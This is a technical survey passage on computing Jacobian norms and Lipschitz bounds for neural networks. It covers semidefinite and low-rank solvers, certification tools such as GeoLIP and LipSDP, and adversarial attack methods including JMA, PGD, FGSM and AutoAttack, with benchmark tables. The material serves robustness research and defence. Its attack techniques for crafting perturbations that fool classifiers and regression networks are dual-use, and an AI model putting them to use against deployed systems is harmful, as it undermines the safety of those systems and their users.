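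For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −1), the first round bounds the norm by 5.12. With δ/ρ = 1/2 and without the mixing in step 2, the second round gives a bound of 4.28 and the third gives 4.124, compared with the true norm of 4.123.

With ρ of order n/δ, the algorithm comes within a factor of 1 + δ of the program's optimum after O(n log n/δ³) rounds. Awasthi and colleagues compare this with an earlier method by Arora, Hazan and Kale, whose running time grows faster by a factor of about √n. The guarantee is still pessimistic, allowing about seven million rounds for n = 1,024 and δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. In practice, Awasthi and colleagues use a smaller ρ, which makes larger steps, and stop when the bound no longer improves noticeably.

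| n | Multiplicative weights (seconds) | MOSEK (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 66.6 |
| 2,000 | 35.7 | 620.6 |
| 3,000 | 143.1 | 1,387.7 |
| 4,000 | 351.8 | 3,454.0 |
| 4,500 | 518.6 | 5,579.9 |

The algorithm was 6 to 17 times as fast as MOSEK, and its bounds were within 0.5% of MOSEK's optimum. On a machine with a GPU, 200 rounds took 105 seconds for n = 5,000 and 30 minutes for n = 20,000. Random Gaussian matrices are probably an easy test, however. Their columns all have nearly the same length, so equal weights are a good starting point. The columns of a trained network's Jacobian may differ much more in length.

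The certificates in the paper are for projection matrices. Awasthi and colleagues projected each colour channel of the CIFAR-10 images onto 200 dimensions, chosen to keep the ∞→2 norm small, and certified norms of 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39 for red, green and blue. Because the channels don't share entries, the norm of the combined projection is at most the square root of the sum of their squares, or 30.22. The trivial bound for any projection of 3,072 entries is √3,072 ≈ 55.42, so a proven ℓ2 guarantee now gives an ℓ∞ guarantee 1.83 times as large as the one from the trivial bound. The ℓ∞ guarantee covers changes in the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, but not changes in pixels.

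The certified bound of 30.22 is at most 23% too high, because a projection of rank r has an ∞→2 norm of at least √r, which here is √600 ≈ 24.5. Speed mattered less than it would for an attack, because the projection is the same for every image and needs certifying only once.

Sign iteration would have been even faster, but Awasthi and colleagues point out that a local optimum is not enough for a certificate, which needs an upper bound on the global optimum.

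### Low-rank factorisation

Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed another way to speed up semidefinite programming in 2003. Their method replaces the n × n matrix X with VVᵀ, where V has n rows and only p columns. Row k of V is the unit-length arrow for input k, now in p dimensions, and the eigenvalue constraint holds automatically. The objective becomes the sum of the squared entries of JV, and its gradient is 2JᵀJV. Computing both takes p forward products and p reverse products, so a solver doesn't need to store G, X or J.

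The program always has a solution of rank r with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ n, so about √(2n) columns are enough to represent one. But the factorised problem is not convex, and a local search might stop at a worse point. Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2016), in *The non-convex Burer–Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs*, proved that with ⌈√(2n)⌉ columns, every local optimum is global for almost all matrices G. *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization* (2018) lowered the requirement slightly, to p(p + 1)/2 + p > n, where p is the number of columns, and showed that a smaller p can fail even when the program's only solution has rank one.

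The theorem covers "almost all" matrices, and *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound* (2022) shows that the method does fail on some of the exceptions. In principle, this matters for Jacobians. A network with few outputs gives a low-rank G, and low-rank matrices have measure zero among symmetric matrices, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Adding a tiny random symmetric matrix to G makes the theorem apply with probability 1.

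A simple update for V is to compute JᵀJV and rescale each row to length 1. When V has a single column, each rescaled row is 1 or −1, and the update is sign iteration. The earlier proof that the value never falls also applies to this update.

The extra columns let the search leave points where sign iteration stops. For the matrix with rows (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −2), sign iteration stops at (+, +, +), with a squared length of 68. With two columns, three arrows pointing the same way are still a fixed point of the update, but even a tiny deviation grows by about 35% per step, and the arrows spread apart until the value reaches the relaxation's optimum of 220/3 ≈ 73.3. An attacker can then round the arrows to signs with random hyperplanes, as before.

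A defender can get a certificate from any V, whether or not the search has finished. Let yₖ be the length of row k of JᵀJV, and let −μ be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(y) − G, or zero if none is negative. Adding μ to every yₖ removes the negative eigenvalues, so

‖J‖²_{∞→2} ≤ y₁ + … + yₙ + nμ.

Boumal and colleagues prove a closely related bound on the distance from the optimum. In the example, even the sign pattern (+, +, +) gives a certificate this way, with y = (40, 16, 12), μ = 5.18 and a bound of 83.5. This is looser than 73.3 but tighter than the 90 from the largest eigenvalue.

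### Solver times from 2024 to 2026

In *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) moved this approach to GPUs. Their solver, cuLoRADS, starts with a number of columns proportional to log n, far fewer than √(2n). The table gives times in seconds for MaxCut relaxations, which have the same constraints as the attacker's program. COPT is a commercial interior-point solver, SDPLR is Burer and Monteiro's approach on a CPU, and LoRADS is the CPU version of cuLoRADS. The first three solvers ran on a laptop and cuLoRADS ran on an NVIDIA H100.

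| Nodes in the graph | COPT | SDPLR | LoRADS | cuLoRADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 57.2 | 42.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 32,768 | not tested | 3,042 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| 262,144 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.7 |
| 16,777,216 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.1 |
| 170,728,175 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 158 |

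Later solvers extended the approach to other programs. In *cuHALLaR*, Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) solved a matrix-completion program with 8 million rows and about 300 million constraints in 142 seconds. They report that their solver is 2 to 25 times as fast as cuLoRADS on many large programs, none of them MaxCut relaxations. In *A Curvature-Aware Rank-Adaptive Distributed Augmented-Lagrangian Solver for Large-Scale SDPs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) spread the work over several graphics cards. Their solver ran up to four times as fast on four cards as on one.

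Low-rank solvers are not always the better choice. On a standard set of 75 sparse programs, Li and colleagues list COPT as the fastest and most accurate solver. It solved 70 programs to a common standard, while their own solver solved 65. cuLoRADS solved 68 by its own stopping rule, but only 56 of those met the common standard. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also found MOSEK faster than SDPLR at every size and density it tested, on graphs small enough for an exact search.

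Accuracy matters most to the defender, since the certificate above multiplies any eigenvalue error μ by n. The graph with 262,144 nodes in the table has about 786,000 edges. Han and colleagues report an error of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ for it, relative to the sum of all the matrix entries. With that error, μ could be as large as 0.24, which would add 64,000 to a bound whose true value is at most 786,000. An attacker could round that solution without worrying about the error, but a defender might have to run the solver for longer.

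### A Jacobian with 150,528 inputs

All of these graphs are sparse. The matrix for the graph with 262,144 nodes has fewer than 2 million nonzero entries, while G for a 224 × 224 colour image has nearly 23 billion, so a solution time of 0.7 seconds is a poor guide to how long such a Jacobian would take. The memory savings do carry over. X takes 181 gigabytes, while V takes 0.66 gigabytes with 549 columns (√(2n), rounded up) and 29 megabytes with 24 columns. Twenty-four is about 2 ln n, which Li and colleagues use as the starting rank.

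The time depends on the number of outputs. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 class scores, the attacker can compute J with 1,000 reverse products and store it in 0.6 gigabytes. Han and colleagues describe 1,000 iterations as common for LoRADS. With J in memory, 1,000 gradient steps take about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations with 24 columns and 3.3 × 10¹⁴ with 549. At 10¹³ operations per second, that is about 1.4 seconds per image with 24 columns and 33 seconds with 549.

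With hundreds of thousands of outputs, J is too large to store, so every step needs new Jacobian products. The power method of Khrulkov and Oseledets took 0.06 seconds per step on VGG-19, and a gradient step takes that long for each column of V. On the same card, 1,000 gradient steps would take 24 minutes with 24 columns and about nine hours with 549. Sixty steps of sign iteration would take less than four seconds. Newer cards would shorten all these times, but their ratios would stay about the same.

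These are estimates from operation counts, and the solver may need more steps for a Jacobian than for a sparse graph. A certificate also requires an accurate eigenvalue computation at the end. Iterative eigenvalue methods approach the true value from the side that makes the certificate too optimistic, so the defender has to add a margin for the remaining error.

### From one input to all inputs

A defender can certify the network itself, not just its linear approximation, by using a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the size of the input change. *RecurJac* (2018) defines the local version as the largest Jacobian norm in a region. If the region is the attacker's ε-box, no allowed perturbation can change the output by more than Kε, regardless of the linearisation error. The global constant covers all inputs.

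Most semidefinite methods bound an even larger quantity, because they treat every pattern of active ReLU units as possible, including many that never occur. Wang and colleagues call the maximum over all these patterns the formal global Lipschitz constant.

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1) has one input and two hidden units. The first unit is on when x is above 0 and the second when x is below −1. Each contributes a slope of 1 when on, and they are never on together. At x = −0.5 the Jacobian is 0, so a linearised attack there predicts no change in the output. The true global Lipschitz constant is 1, which the formal constant overstates as 2.

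The formal constant depends only on the weights, so one computation works for every image. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used their 2018 program this way to bound how fast the difference between two class scores can change. A prediction is safe if its margin over every other class exceeds Kε, where K is the bound for that pair of classes. Ten classes require 45 bounds, one for each pair. Because each score difference is a single output, the norm at one input is easy to compute, and only the maximum over activation patterns is hard to find.

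Wang and colleagues built their relaxation into a tool, GeoLIP, and extended it to deeper networks. On MNIST networks, they compared GeoLIP with LiPopt, an earlier tool based on polynomial optimisation, and with the product of the weight matrices' norms. The second column of the table gives the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

| Hidden layers × units | Sampled gradients | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product of norms |
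|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 1 × 256 | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |
| 7 × 64 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | could not run | 8.2 × 10⁷ |

GeoLIP's bounds were 20% to 60% tighter than those of earlier tools on small networks. With 16 units, trying every activation pattern gave an exact value of 175.24, so GeoLIP's bound was less than 6% too high. GeoLIP took 22 seconds on that network and 71 seconds with 256 units, while LiPopt took 26 and 45 minutes. The approximation guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer. On the deep network, GeoLIP's bound was about 10,000 times smaller than the product of norms but still more than seven times the largest sampled gradient. Sampling may explain some of that gap, since random inputs can easily miss the steepest regions.

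### LipSDP and its successors

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the effect of ℓ2 perturbations. Suppose two inputs differ by Δx, so that the input to hidden unit i differs by Δyᵢ and its output by Δsᵢ. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so Δsᵢ lies between 0 and Δyᵢ, and Δsᵢ(Δyᵢ − Δsᵢ) is never negative. For one hidden layer with output weights u, LipSDP looks for the smallest K² for which some non-negative numbers λᵢ satisfy

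K²‖Δx‖² − (u · Δs)² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢΔsᵢ(Δyᵢ − Δsᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δs. For any real pair of inputs, the right-hand side is at least zero. The left-hand side must then be at least zero too, which means that the output changes by at most K‖Δx‖. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix are linear in K² and the λ's, and the result is a semidefinite program.

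This argument no longer includes the units' thresholds, so LipSDP can't rule out impossible activation patterns. For the two-unit network above, it gives a bound of 2. Wang and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of their own relaxation for ℓ2 perturbations, so the factor √(π/2) also applies to it. They also warn against the tightest variant, LipSDP-Network, because Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that its results are not always valid upper bounds.

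Each further layer adds a block to LipSDP's matrix, which makes deep networks slow to certify. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes two ways to speed this up, splitting the program into smaller ones or rewriting it for first-order methods, but calls both much less scalable than multiplying the layers' norms. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) covers two newer methods. ECLipsE finds a solution that satisfies LipSDP's constraints but may not be optimal, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. EP-LipSDP turns the program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum.

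Other methods bound the Jacobian over a region around one image. *RecurJac* computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry and keeps the larger absolute value. The resulting matrix has no negative entries, so its ∞→2 norm is easy to find, but the bound ignores conflicts between signs. Even if the limits are exact, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −1) gets a bound of 5 instead of 4.12. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) tightens such limits and, if time allows, divides the problem into cases to tighten them further. According to its conclusion, the approach suits the ℓ∞ norm and may give much looser bounds for the Euclidean norm.

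### Exact computation

The simplest exact method for the ∞→2 norm at one data point is to try all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sign patterns of the n inputs, counting a pattern and its negation as one. If each pattern differs from the last by one sign, updating the output change and its length takes about 40 operations for ten outputs. At 10¹⁰ operations per second, 30 inputs take two seconds, 40 take 37 minutes and 50 take 26 days. The method therefore becomes impractical at roughly the size of a 7 × 7 greyscale image.

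The exact answer is much easier to find for networks with very few outputs. The best sign pattern always consists of the signs of Jᵀu for some direction u in the output space. With two outputs, u rotates in a plane and a sign changes only when u becomes perpendicular to a column of J, so half a turn produces at most n patterns for n inputs. For the matrix with rows (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −2), the three patterns have squared lengths 68, 52 and 72, and the largest is the exact answer. For a 784-pixel image, there are at most 306,937 patterns to check with three outputs, but the limit rises to about 3 × 10²⁰ with ten.

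Branch and bound avoids checking every pattern by fixing some signs and bounding what the others can add. In the same example, suppose the search has found a squared length of 72. If the first two signs are equal, the squared length is 60 ± 8, or at most 68, so the search can discard both patterns at once. For larger problems, *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* uses the semidefinite program for the bounds. The method is exact if it finishes, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

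Exact Lipschitz constants are harder, because the Jacobian itself varies. Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis proved in 2020 that even approximating the constant of a ReLU network for ℓ∞ perturbations within a constant factor is NP-hard. They also gave an exact method, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) classes as mixed-integer linear programming. Such a program has a variable a for each ReLU, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The chain rule multiplies a by some quantity v, and if |v| is at most M, four linear inequalities express the product z = av:

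−Ma ≤ z ≤ Ma and v − M(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ v + M(1 − a).

Further constraints tie each a to the network's input, so the program excludes activation patterns that never occur. For the two-unit network, the program would return 1, whereas the semidefinite bounds are 2. Units that stay on or off throughout the region need no variable, which makes small regions easier than large ones.

The number of undecided units limits all these methods. Wang and colleagues' search over activation patterns took 4.8 seconds with 16 hidden units (65,536 patterns), but did not finish within 20 hours with 256 units. *LipBaB* (2021) uses branch and bound to compute local or global constants for any ℓp norm, and *ExLipBaB* (2026) does so for piecewise linear networks. Its tests include networks trained on the absolute-value function. If a user stops *ExLipBaB* early, the current upper bound is still valid. *Local Lipschitz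 Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) handles hundreds of ReLUs in a single hidden layer by solving a semidefinite program for an upper bound under Euclidean perturbations, then using the dual solution to test whether the bound is exact.

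## Since 2018: whether a larger Jacobian norm gives a stronger attack

A better solver finds a perturbation with a larger predicted effect, but the prediction comes from a linear approximation, so a perturbation with a smaller predicted effect may do more damage on the real network. Some earlier results already suggested this. Khrulkov and Oseledets found their best attacks on the VGG networks at the layers with the smallest singular values, and in few-pixel attacks on large images, the gradient was least reliable for the pixels where it was steepest. A simple bound gives the budgets at which the better linearised solution is sure to be the stronger attack.

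### How far the first-order prediction can be trusted

Suppose the Jacobian changes at a rate of at most β. That is, moving the input by δ changes J by a matrix whose ∞→2 norm is at most β‖δ‖_∞. Now move the input in a straight line from x to x + η, where no entry of η exceeds ε in absolute value. After a fraction t of the way, the Jacobian has changed by at most βtε in norm. Multiplying that change by η gives a vector of length at most βtε². Adding up these errors over the whole move gives

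‖f(x + η) − f(x) − Jη‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ βtε² dt = βε²/2.

For the two-input function in the first section, β is √8, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.0141. The actual error was (0.01, 0.01), whose length exactly equals the bound.

The prediction may be too high for one perturbation and too low for another, so the one predicted to be stronger is certain to be stronger only if the predicted effects differ by more than βε². In the three-column example, the predicted effect is √72 ε ≈ 8.485ε for the exact signs and √68 ε ≈ 8.246ε for the greedy signs. The difference is 0.239ε, so the exact signs are certain to give the stronger attack only when ε is below 0.239/β.

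More generally, let a fast method reach a fraction ρ of the norm. The exact solution is sure to do more damage only while

βε < (1 − ρ)‖J‖_{∞→2}.

The left side bounds how much the Jacobian can change between the centre of the box and its edge. In the three-column example, this bound must stay below 2.8% of the norm. If the fast method reaches only 80% of the norm, the limit rises to 20%, so a large improvement in the linearised solution can tolerate much more change in the Jacobian than a small one.

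The order can reverse soon after the guarantee ends. Add the term βη₁η₂/2 to the first output of the example, which makes the Jacobian change at a rate of exactly β. With s = βε, the squared output changes, divided by ε², are

- 68 + 8s + s²/4 for the greedy signs (+, +, +)
- 72 − 6s + s²/4 for the exact signs (+, −, +).

The greedy signs give the stronger attack once s exceeds 2/7, or ε exceeds 0.286/β. But reversing the exact signs to (−, +, −) leaves the first-order prediction unchanged and gives 72 + 6s + s²/4, which remains larger than the greedy result until ε reaches 2/β. Running the network on both η and −η, as Gupta and colleagues do, takes one more evaluation and here raises the threshold sevenfold.

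A ReLU network has no finite β, because its Jacobian jumps at the borders between linear cells. If D is the largest ∞→2 norm of the change in the Jacobian anywhere in the box, the prediction is off by at most Dε. The prediction is exact when the whole box lies in one cell. Otherwise, two predicted effects must differ by more than 2Dε to guarantee that the larger predicted effect is also the larger actual effect.

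### One better solution or many linearisations

Iterative methods can update the Jacobian with almost no extra computation. A PGD step that maximises the output change uses the Jacobian at the current point. It takes about as much work as a step of sign iteration, because it only replaces the forward product with an ordinary evaluation of the network.

The attacker has to choose between computing the Jacobian and running more PGD steps only with methods that need the whole Jacobian, such as the greedy sign rule. For an autoencoder with 784 inputs, the whole Jacobian takes 784 forward products, which is as much computation as roughly 80 to 800 PGD steps by the running times in the first section. In the 2018 experiments, the greedy attack was competitive with linear attacks of 10 and 20 steps, so a comparison at equal computation would have given the linear attack many more steps. The greedy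 attack still has an advantage on parallel hardware, because the 784 products can run at the same time, while PGD steps must run one after another.

Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, provide unusually clear evidence for repeating the linearisation. They look for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that makes a classifier choose a given wrong class. Once linearised, this problem is convex, so a standard solver finds its optimum, and an attack can't fail because the linearised problem was solved poorly.

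Beuzeville and colleagues proposed two attacks in 2021. The one-shot attack solves the linearised problem once and scales the result until the class changes. The iterative attack moves a tenth of the way along each solution, recomputes the Jacobian and solves again, about 30 times. In a comparison on 100 MNIST images, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target, the iterative attack needed clearly smaller perturbations. Part of the gain may come from including the pixel range in each problem, whereas the one-shot attack clips out-of-range values afterwards. The network had a single hidden layer of 100 smooth units, so relinearising helped even where the nonlinearity was mild.

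When any wrong class would do, the iterative attack also needed slightly smaller perturbations than DeepFool and PGD. Beerens and Higham attribute this both to the repetition and to optimising over all the outputs together at each step. An attack can therefore solve each linearisation well and also solve many of them when the problem is small.

Beerens and Higham used the same experiments to test whether a large Jacobian norm identifies vulnerable images. For 1,000 images, they compared the size of the successful perturbation with a condition number, the largest singular value of J multiplied by ‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. The correlation was −0.52, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. For attacks that change each pixel in proportion to its brightness, they used a similar number based on the ∞→∞ norm, and the correlations were only −0.33 and −0.34. They suggest that these attacks needed larger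 perturbations, which made the linear approximation less accurate. The condition number also leaves out the margin between the class scores, which the attacker has to overcome.

In the one direct comparison between semidefinite programming and a fast attack on a trained network, semidefinite programming succeeded on more images. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) attacks an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs. The attack rounds the solution of a semidefinite program to a perturbation. It succeeded on 30% of the images on which PGD, the fast attack, had failed, 45 images in all, and also on the images where PGD had succeeded.

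PGD's local search evidently missed many adversarial examples, though more steps or restarts might have found some of them. The method is for networks with one hidden layer, and the test counts wrong classifications, not the change in a regression output. None of the regression studies discussed so far rounds the semidefinite program for a trained network's ∞→2 norm and then tests the resulting signs on the network. How much less the greedy rule changes the network's actual output than those signs would is therefore still unmeasured, even for the small autoencoder of 2018.

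### JMA: an exact linearised solution for targeted attacks

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, also solve the linearised problem exactly, and they test the result on much larger networks. Their Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack searches for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that produces a chosen output class or set of labels.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the outputs by a vector d. Under the linear approximation, the smallest perturbation that does this is

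δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, with ‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

The square root of the second expression is a Mahalanobis distance, a length that gives some directions more weight than others. Here a direction in output space gets more weight when the inputs have little influence on it. The attacker chooses the d that reaches the target class with the smallest distance.

For example, let J have rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and let the two class scores be 0 and 2. The attacker wants to make the scores equal. The shortest move in output space that does this raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which requires the perturbation (0.25, −1), with length 1.03. Raising the first score by 1.88 and lowering the second by 0.12 also makes them equal, but requires a perturbation of length only 0.485, because the first score is four times as sensitive.

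With more classes, the target region has one linear inequality for each competing class. Standard methods can solve the resulting non-negative least-squares problem, which has one unknown per inequality. Because this problem minimises a convex function, it avoids the NP-hardness of computing the ∞→2 norm, which requires maximising one.

One solution is enough in theory, but if the full perturbation doesn't reach the target in practice, the attack takes a short step in the same direction, computes a new Jacobian and solves again. After it succeeds, a binary search makes the last perturbation as small as possible.

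Tondi and colleagues tested the attack on 200 images per task with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The table includes classifiers that represent each class by a codeword of several bits, so an attacker has to change many outputs together. The Carlini–Wagner attack raises the target class's score above the highest competing score, and LOTS pushes the outputs towards the average outputs of images from the target class. Distortion is the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of colour values, in the units reported.

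| Task | Attack | Success (%) | Distortion (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary outputs | JMA, short steps | 81 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary outputs | JMA, long steps | 98 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary outputs | Carlini–Wagner | 82 | 0.79 | 1,885 |
| Traffic signs, codewords | JMA | 98 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Traffic signs, codewords | attack designed for codewords | 93 | 1.9 | 2,313 |
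| CIFAR-10, codewords | JMA | 100 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, codewords | LOTS | 100 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| MNIST, codewords | JMA | 100 | 58 | 45.5 |
| MNIST, codewords | LOTS | 78 | 43 | 600 |

On the ordinary classifier, JMA was about 250 times as fast as the Carlini–Wagner attack at nearly equal success rates, but its perturbations were twice as large. When the classifier used codewords, JMA was faster and usually needed smaller perturbations.

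JMA's advantage grew with the number of outputs the attacker had to change. On photographs with 20 possible object labels, JMA and a multi-label version of Carlini–Wagner both always succeeded in changing about two labels, but JMA was 64 times as fast. When the goal was to change ten labels, JMA succeeded on nearly 90% of images, 16 percentage points more than Carlini–Wagner. When the goal was to change all 20, JMA succeeded on 26% of images and Carlini–Wagner on none.

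So a joint solution helps when many outputs have to move in particular directions. But even JMA usually needs more than one linearisation. On the traffic-sign classifier with ordinary outputs, it took 16 to 51 iterations on average, including binary search steps. The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes, and on a vision transformer with 2,000 classes, an attack took between 160 and 446 seconds per image. The tests leave out PGD and AutoAttack because they need a new loss function for codewords or multiple labels, although both would have worked on the ordinary traffic-sign classifier.

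### When the largest output change is the wrong goal

The ∞→2 norm of the Jacobian J measures how far an attacker can move the output. In a regression task, a large movement does no harm if the correct output moves the same way. For example, an autoencoder that copies any 784-pixel image perfectly has the identity matrix as its Jacobian, with an ∞→2 norm of 28, but it makes no error if the task is to reproduce the altered image. The relevant matrix for that task is J − I. If the task were instead to recover the original image, every movement of the output would count as damage.

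*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* examines this problem for networks that replace numerical solvers of differential equations. Changing the input also changes the solver's answer, so the damage is the distance between the network's output and the solver's output at the new input. Let e be the network's output minus the solver's at the original input, and let H be the network's Jacobian minus the solver's at that input.

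The largest singular value of H gives the greatest possible movement of e, which occurs along an input direction v₁. As in the earlier case of a fixed target, the squared error initially grows fastest along a different direction, here Hᵀe, which also depends on the existing error.

The experiments compared both quantities with the damage done by multi-step attacks. They covered the Burgers equation (a one-dimensional model of fluid flow), Darcy flow through a porous material, and the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. The table gives correlations across inputs, using several trained networks for Burgers and Darcy flow. The attacks on Darcy flow switched entries of a two-valued input, while the other attacks limited the Euclidean norm of the perturbation.

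| Equation | Budget | Norm of the network's Jacobian | Norm of H | Length of Hᵀe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.005 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Burgers | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Darcy flow | 2 entries | −0.34 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Darcy flow | 1,722 entries | −0.42 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The length of Hᵀe was the best predictor on all three equations when the budget was small. For large budgets, its lead shrank on Burgers, and the order reversed on Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes figures come from only 20 inputs and one network, but a reversal is plausible because a local gradient gives little information about a distant point.

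Comparing directions gave a similar result. On Burgers, the perturbation from the multi-step attack was on average 39° from Hᵀe and 75° from v₁. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so v₁ predicted the perturbation's direction poorly, but better than a random direction would.

On Burgers, the network's Jacobian was a poor guide to which perturbations would most increase the error, because the network and the solver were most sensitive to nearly the same input directions. At five test inputs, the largest singular values of their Jacobians averaged 3.90 and 4.10, and the corresponding directions were 5° apart. The largest singular value of H was 0.87, in a direction 74° from the network's. At a budget of 1, an attack that maximised the change in the network's output produced an average error of 0.099. An attack that maximised the error itself, using the solver's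 gradient as well, produced an average error of 0.726.

Training can even make a network more robust while the norm of H grows. On Darcy flow, adversarial training against the true error cut the damage from attacks by 82%, to the lowest level of any method tested. It also raised the norm of H by 85%, the highest of any method, and reduced the length of Hᵀe by a third.

These comparisons use the Euclidean norm for input changes or a limit on the number of switched entries. The ℓ∞ version of the error-aligned attack is ε · sign(Hᵀe), by the argument behind FGSM. Computing it requires no semidefinite program or iteration, but the attacker has to know the correct output and how that output changes with the input.

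### Regression attacks at equal computation

The same experiments also compare power iteration with PGD on the real networks. At each step, power iteration replaces the old perturbation with one at the edge of the budget, in the direction of the current gradient. This update is the power method when the Jacobian is held fixed and the objective is the output change. Ordinary PGD adds a short step to the old perturbation instead. Both use one gradient per step, so equal numbers of steps take about the same computation.

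On Burgers, the replacement updates reached the edge of the budget within a few steps and quickly caused large errors. The additive updates took many steps to move outward, but eventually caused errors nearly as large, and slightly larger in a few settings. Replacement also worked well on Darcy flow, but on Navier–Stokes, additive steps reached a much larger error than replacement did. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* attributes the difference to the shape of the loss: large jumps work on Burgers because many directions are damaging, but they easily miss the narrow damaging region on Navier–Stokes.

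For image autoencoders, the closest evidence compares attack objectives rather than types of update. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues count the operations in each step of GRILL, their attack that multiplies the output change by changes in the intermediate layers. One step takes 1.73 × 10¹¹ operations on NVAE and 1.40 × 10¹¹ on DiffAE, the same as for the older attacks on the compressed code. GRILL's gains on these networks therefore come from using each gradient better. More steps would probably not have closed the gap, since the older attacks levelled off early.

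On some autoencoders, GRILL's advantage grew when a defence adjusted the compressed code before decoding. When both attacks took the defence into account, GRILL caused up to 102% more distortion than the strongest older attack on NVAE and up to 78% more on a β-VAE. On DiffAE the gain was at most 15%, about the same as without the defence. GRILL had no advantage on the masked autoencoder, where the defence worked less well.

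The comparison includes neither a single-step attack nor sign iteration. Sign iteration ignores the size of the gradient, so small gradients alone would not stop it, but it could still fail if the layers that shrink the gradient also remove the information about which signs are best.

### What a weak attack costs

An attack that is too weak makes a network look safer than it is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates the worst-case vulnerability of classifiers. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes this to FGSM always moving by the full budget, which leaves most of the box unexplored. This matters only when the loss is nonlinear, because a linear loss reaches its maximum at a corner of the box.

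Suppose that at a distance t along the FGSM direction, the loss has risen by t − t²/ε, where ε is the attack budget. The slope is 1 at the start and −1 at t = ε. The full step of length ε does not raise the loss, but half the step raises it by ε/4. A defender who tests only with FGSM would conclude that the network is robust in this direction.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 because weak testing of defences was common. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. The user has no settings to tune, so a poor choice of step size can't make a defence look strong. For all but one of more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack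 became the standard test for classifiers under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and the public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it. Its losses compare class scores, so it doesn't apply to autoencoders or other regression networks.

A weak attack can do more harm when used for training than for testing. Single-step adversarial training is attractive because it needs only one extra gradient per training step. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter used FGSM from a random starting point to train a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, with 45% accuracy against PGD at a budget of 8/255. But such training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD quickly falls to nearly zero while accuracy against FGSM stays high.

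The bent loss above is one way to explain this. Training can lower the loss at the point FGSM reaches either by making the network flat around the image, which gives real robustness, or by bending the loss so that the full step lands somewhere harmless. Bending the loss leaves damaging points closer to the image, which single-step training does not test.

GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed in 2020, discourages the bending directly by penalizing differences in direction between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box. This keeps the linear approximation accurate enough for a single step to remain a strong attack, but computing the penalty is slow because it requires differentiating through gradients. N-FGSM, a 2022 method by Pau de Jorge and colleagues, adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result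 back to the budget. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness and trained about three times as fast.
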